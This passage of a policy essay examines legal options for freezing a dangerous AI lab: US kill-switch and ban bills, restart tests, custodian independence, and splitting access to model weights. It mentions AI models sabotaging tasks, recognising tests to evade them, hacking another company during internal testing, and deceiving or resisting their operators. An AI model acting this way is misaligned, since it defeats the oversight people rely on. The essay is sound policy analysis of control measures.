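US bills already mention state control of advanced AI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models and propose options for overseeing them, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Those options would apply if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Superintelligence here means AI that matches or exceeds people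 at most tasks and might escape human control.

The bill therefore asks for a study of nationalisation but does not authorise it. MIRI, an AI safety institute, welcomes the clause as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously (*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). The Cairo Review found the same phrase in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and called it "an early marker of contingency planning".

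The bill would require developers to give the department their model weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill has no rule on what would then happen to the weights the department had collected. A government could therefore still hold copies of dangerous models after the reason for collecting them had lapsed.

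The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers, which include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day. Over a year that comes to

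$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion,

which is a heavy fine but far less than the $175 billion that a restart was worth to shareholders in the earlier example.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would create a federal agency to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say today's best models already do that, so the agency might have to decide very early what to destroy.

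The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on the Sanders plan, Hawley's bill or a separate kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass, though that was before the November midterms.

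### A single purpose

FHFA could use Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the public's benefit because a clause in the law let it act in its own interests, and the Supreme Court read that clause broadly in *Collins v. Yellen*. A law for a frozen lab could omit that clause and order the custodian to keep the models off, guard them and preserve evidence. It could also forbid the custodian to consider any other benefit.

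Almost any use of a model can pass for safety work. An agency that wanted the model to find security flaws in the electricity grid would say, truthfully, that fixing them makes people safer. A rule that lists permitted acts would be harder to interpret too broadly than one that sets a goal. It might allow only tests on isolated computers.

Congress can also add a purpose to a custodian's mandate later, as it did in October 2008 when it told FHFA to maximise help for homeowners. No Congress can stop a later one from changing the law, so the safeguards here can only make a restart slower and more public.

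### Restart conditions and an outside judge

The Milan court that closed Ilva's furnaces set out what the company had to fix before relighting them. Japan's nuclear regulator did much the same at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and the reactor stayed off until TEPCO complied. For a frozen lab, the law could list tests a model must pass and have an outside body judge the results.

By contrast, nobody published conditions when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Cairo Review essay says officials, intelligence agencies, labs and cloud companies appear to have "improvised a decision process in real time". Anthropic repaired the flaw, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the repair was enough.

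Writing a good condition is difficult. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in 10,000 tasks, and the law requires it to complete 1,000 test tasks without sabotage. The chance that it passes is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

A model that sabotaged one task in 10,000 would sabotage about 100 a day if it handled a million tasks daily. Testers would need to check roughly 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, but a model that can recognise a test might not.

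Repeated applications cause another problem. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a review by luck and its owners can apply ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

provided the reviews are independent. The law should therefore require evidence of a real change to the model before a new application.

The Sanders–Casar pause has a different weakness. It would end when the regulator was ready, whether or not anyone had shown a particular model to be safe. A president could shorten the pause by filling the department quickly or extend it by leaving posts empty. The bill does have a later check. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. But models can also do harm inside a lab, as the OpenAI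 model that prompted the Kill Switch Act did when it hacked another company during an internal test.

### A custodian who can refuse

DeMarco could refuse principal forgiveness partly because the White House believed it could not dismiss him. After *Collins* and the 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, an American official running a frozen lab would have little protection from dismissal.

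A judge could appoint the custodian instead, as the Amsterdam court did at Nexperia. US judges already appoint receivers in ordinary lawsuits, and the president cannot dismiss them. The Supreme Court might object if the custodian had powers as broad as FHFA's, which the Court treated as executive. It would be less likely to object to a custodian who only guards a model and keeps records.

Taking away the custodian's power to restart the model might be simpler. If the power to approve a restart belonged to a court alone, the custodian could truthfully tell the president that a more compliant replacement couldn't restart the model either. The pressure would shift to the government's lawyers and to the outside testers, who would need protection of their own.

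Independence also has drawbacks. A custodian whom nobody can dismiss may be careless or hold out for bad reasons, and the protection lasts only as long as the appointment. DeMarco's successor kept his ban for two years, then lifted it for one round of offers.

### Money that does not come from the lab

Congress could set aside several years of funding at the start so that a frozen lab's custodian would not be tempted to count on income from a restart, as TEPCO did. The money would have to pay for guards, testers and the few people who understand the model. The custodian would also need the authority to cancel contracts for computing power that the lab no longer used.

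An annual budget would be weaker protection, because a government could cut the funding of a custodian that refused to cooperate. At Palisades, Holtec did not have to pay for the restart from the plant's own earnings, because the federal government offered loans and helped to pay for the electricity. Other agencies could likewise fund a restart at a lab, even if its custodian had plenty of money and did not want one. Congress would therefore also need to forbid them from doing so until the model had met the conditions.

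### An end date

A deadline suited the Resolution Trust Corporation because the agency was selling off a shrinking stock of property. At a frozen lab, the effect of a deadline depends largely on what happens when it arrives. If the freeze lapses, supporters of a restart only have to wait. If the law instead requires the model to be deleted unless a court finds a reason to keep it, delay hurts their chances.

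Governments also tend to extend deadlines. FHFA extended its refinancing programme seven times, and Germany turned its temporary trusteeship over Rosneft's subsidiaries into an unlimited one.

Setting a deadline for the custody but not for the ban may help. After two years, say, the owners could get back their offices, their chips and any harmless products, while the dangerous model stayed in a vault under a court's control. The custodian would no longer be responsible for thousands of jobs, and the owners would have a business to run that did not depend on restarting the model. But the owners would also regain the staff and equipment needed to build a similar model, so the ban would have to cover new training as well.

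### Publishing every request

DeMarco published his analysis, so anyone could see what he had refused and why. The details of FHFA's January 2026 instruction to buy bonds, by contrast, became public through an email that a reporter obtained.

A rule could require the custodian of a frozen lab to publish every request within two weeks, including the agency's name, the intended use and the answer. Intelligence agencies would object, with some justification, that a request to search a rival's networks should stay secret. The custodian could send those requests in full to the court and congressional committees, and publish only their number.

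This might discourage embarrassing requests but would do little about popular ones. A hospital group that asked for help against hackers would probably welcome the publicity. Officials could also make requests by telephone, and staff could extend a permitted test without asking anyone. An outside auditor could check for that by comparing the lab's use of computing power with the tests the custodian had approved.

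### What to do with the weights

Palisades could restart because Holtec had not yet dismantled it. For an AI model, the nearest thing to dismantling is deleting its weights.

Whatever the custodian decides to do with the weights, it must first find every copy. Copies might be on cloud companies' servers, classified government systems or a thief's computers. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so even deleting every known copy cannot guarantee that a model is gone.

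*Deleting the weights* makes a restart hardest, because someone would have to train the model again, but a restart would still be possible. A custodian cannot delete the researchers' unwritten knowledge, which jhallard considers very important to a lab. If the training data and code also survive, former staff could build a similar model, probably at lower cost as methods improve.

*Keeping the weights offline* means storing them on machines with no outside connection. The custodian can record a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change, and researchers can study the model on isolated computers. But whoever controls those machines can order a restart.

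*Dividing access* takes that power away from any single party. The custodian encrypts the weights and splits the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party receives a different point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. To require three parties, the custodian uses a curve instead of a line.

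Suppose a court, a safety regulator, Congress's auditors, the lab's owners and an independent laboratory each hold a share, and any three can unlock the model. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to a restart, the chance that at least three do is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

That is less than a tenth of the risk with a single holder. But the calculation assumes that the parties decide independently, and a war or an economic crisis could sway all of them at once. If three of them lost their shares, nobody could unlock the model again. Someone could also copy the model once it is unlocked for a test, so the test has to run on a secure machine that erases the unlocked copy afterwards.

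| | Delete | Keep offline | Divide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Only saved records remain | Can continue on isolated computers | Can continue, but each session needs several parties |
| Evidence | Courts cannot rerun the model | Survives, if courts trust the holder | Survives, and one party cannot easily tamper with it |
| Owners' claims | Nothing to return; strongest case for compensation | Owners may recover the model, and may claim for lost use | The same, and owners can hold a share |
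| Later restart | Requires new training | A few days' work once the holder agrees | A few days' work once enough parties agree |

Compensation for a deleted model might be small, because a model that nobody may lawfully run has little market value. The loss to research could matter more. Studying a model that has deceived its operators may be the best way to learn to prevent or detect deception in the next one. Deleting the model early would also help a lab that wanted to hide its negligence.

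Keeping one copy with divided access and deleting the rest therefore seems the best choice while investigators are still learning from the model. Deleting the last copy too makes more sense when they have finished, or immediately if they doubt they can protect it from theft.

### The case against binding a custodian

The danger that justified a freeze may pass. Researchers may learn to repair the model, or other models may turn out to have the same dangerous skill, as Anthropic argued in June, so that keeping this one off protects nobody. A rigid ban would then waste a valuable asset and might discourage the next government from freezing anything.

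A frozen model might also save lives. If hackers were shutting down hospitals and the model could find the weakness they were using, a custodian who refused to run it would share responsibility for the harm. Rules that ignored this would probably be dropped in the first emergency.

Elected governments have good reasons to change priorities too. Northern Rock's original plan to shrink was worsening a mortgage shortage when ministers reversed it. Palisades may prove similar, since its restart would supply 800 megawatts of power and had the support of administrations of both parties. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the Kill Switch Act but did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, because he wanted "a more measured approach".

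Conditional restart is meant to meet these objections without leaving the decision to whoever is under pressure that week. If the danger ends, the model can return to use once it passes its tests. In an emergency, the court could allow one named task for a few days. For example, the model might search the hospitals' software for flaws on an isolated machine, and staff would take out only a list of those flaws for people to check. A government that wanted more could ask Congress to change the conditions, and would have to defend the change in public.

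The emergency exception is the part most open to abuse, since agencies would soon learn to call their requests urgent. A fixed time limit and a new hearing for each extension would help. The exception would still be risky with a model that deceives its operators, because the list of the model's flaws might omit the most important one.

Sometimes nobody will know how to write the tests. If experts cannot explain why a model resisted its operators, they cannot specify what would count as a repair. Lawmakers would then have to choose between keeping the model off indefinitely and accepting a risk they could not measure. A rule allowing a restart "when the model is safe" would only leave that choice to the custodian.
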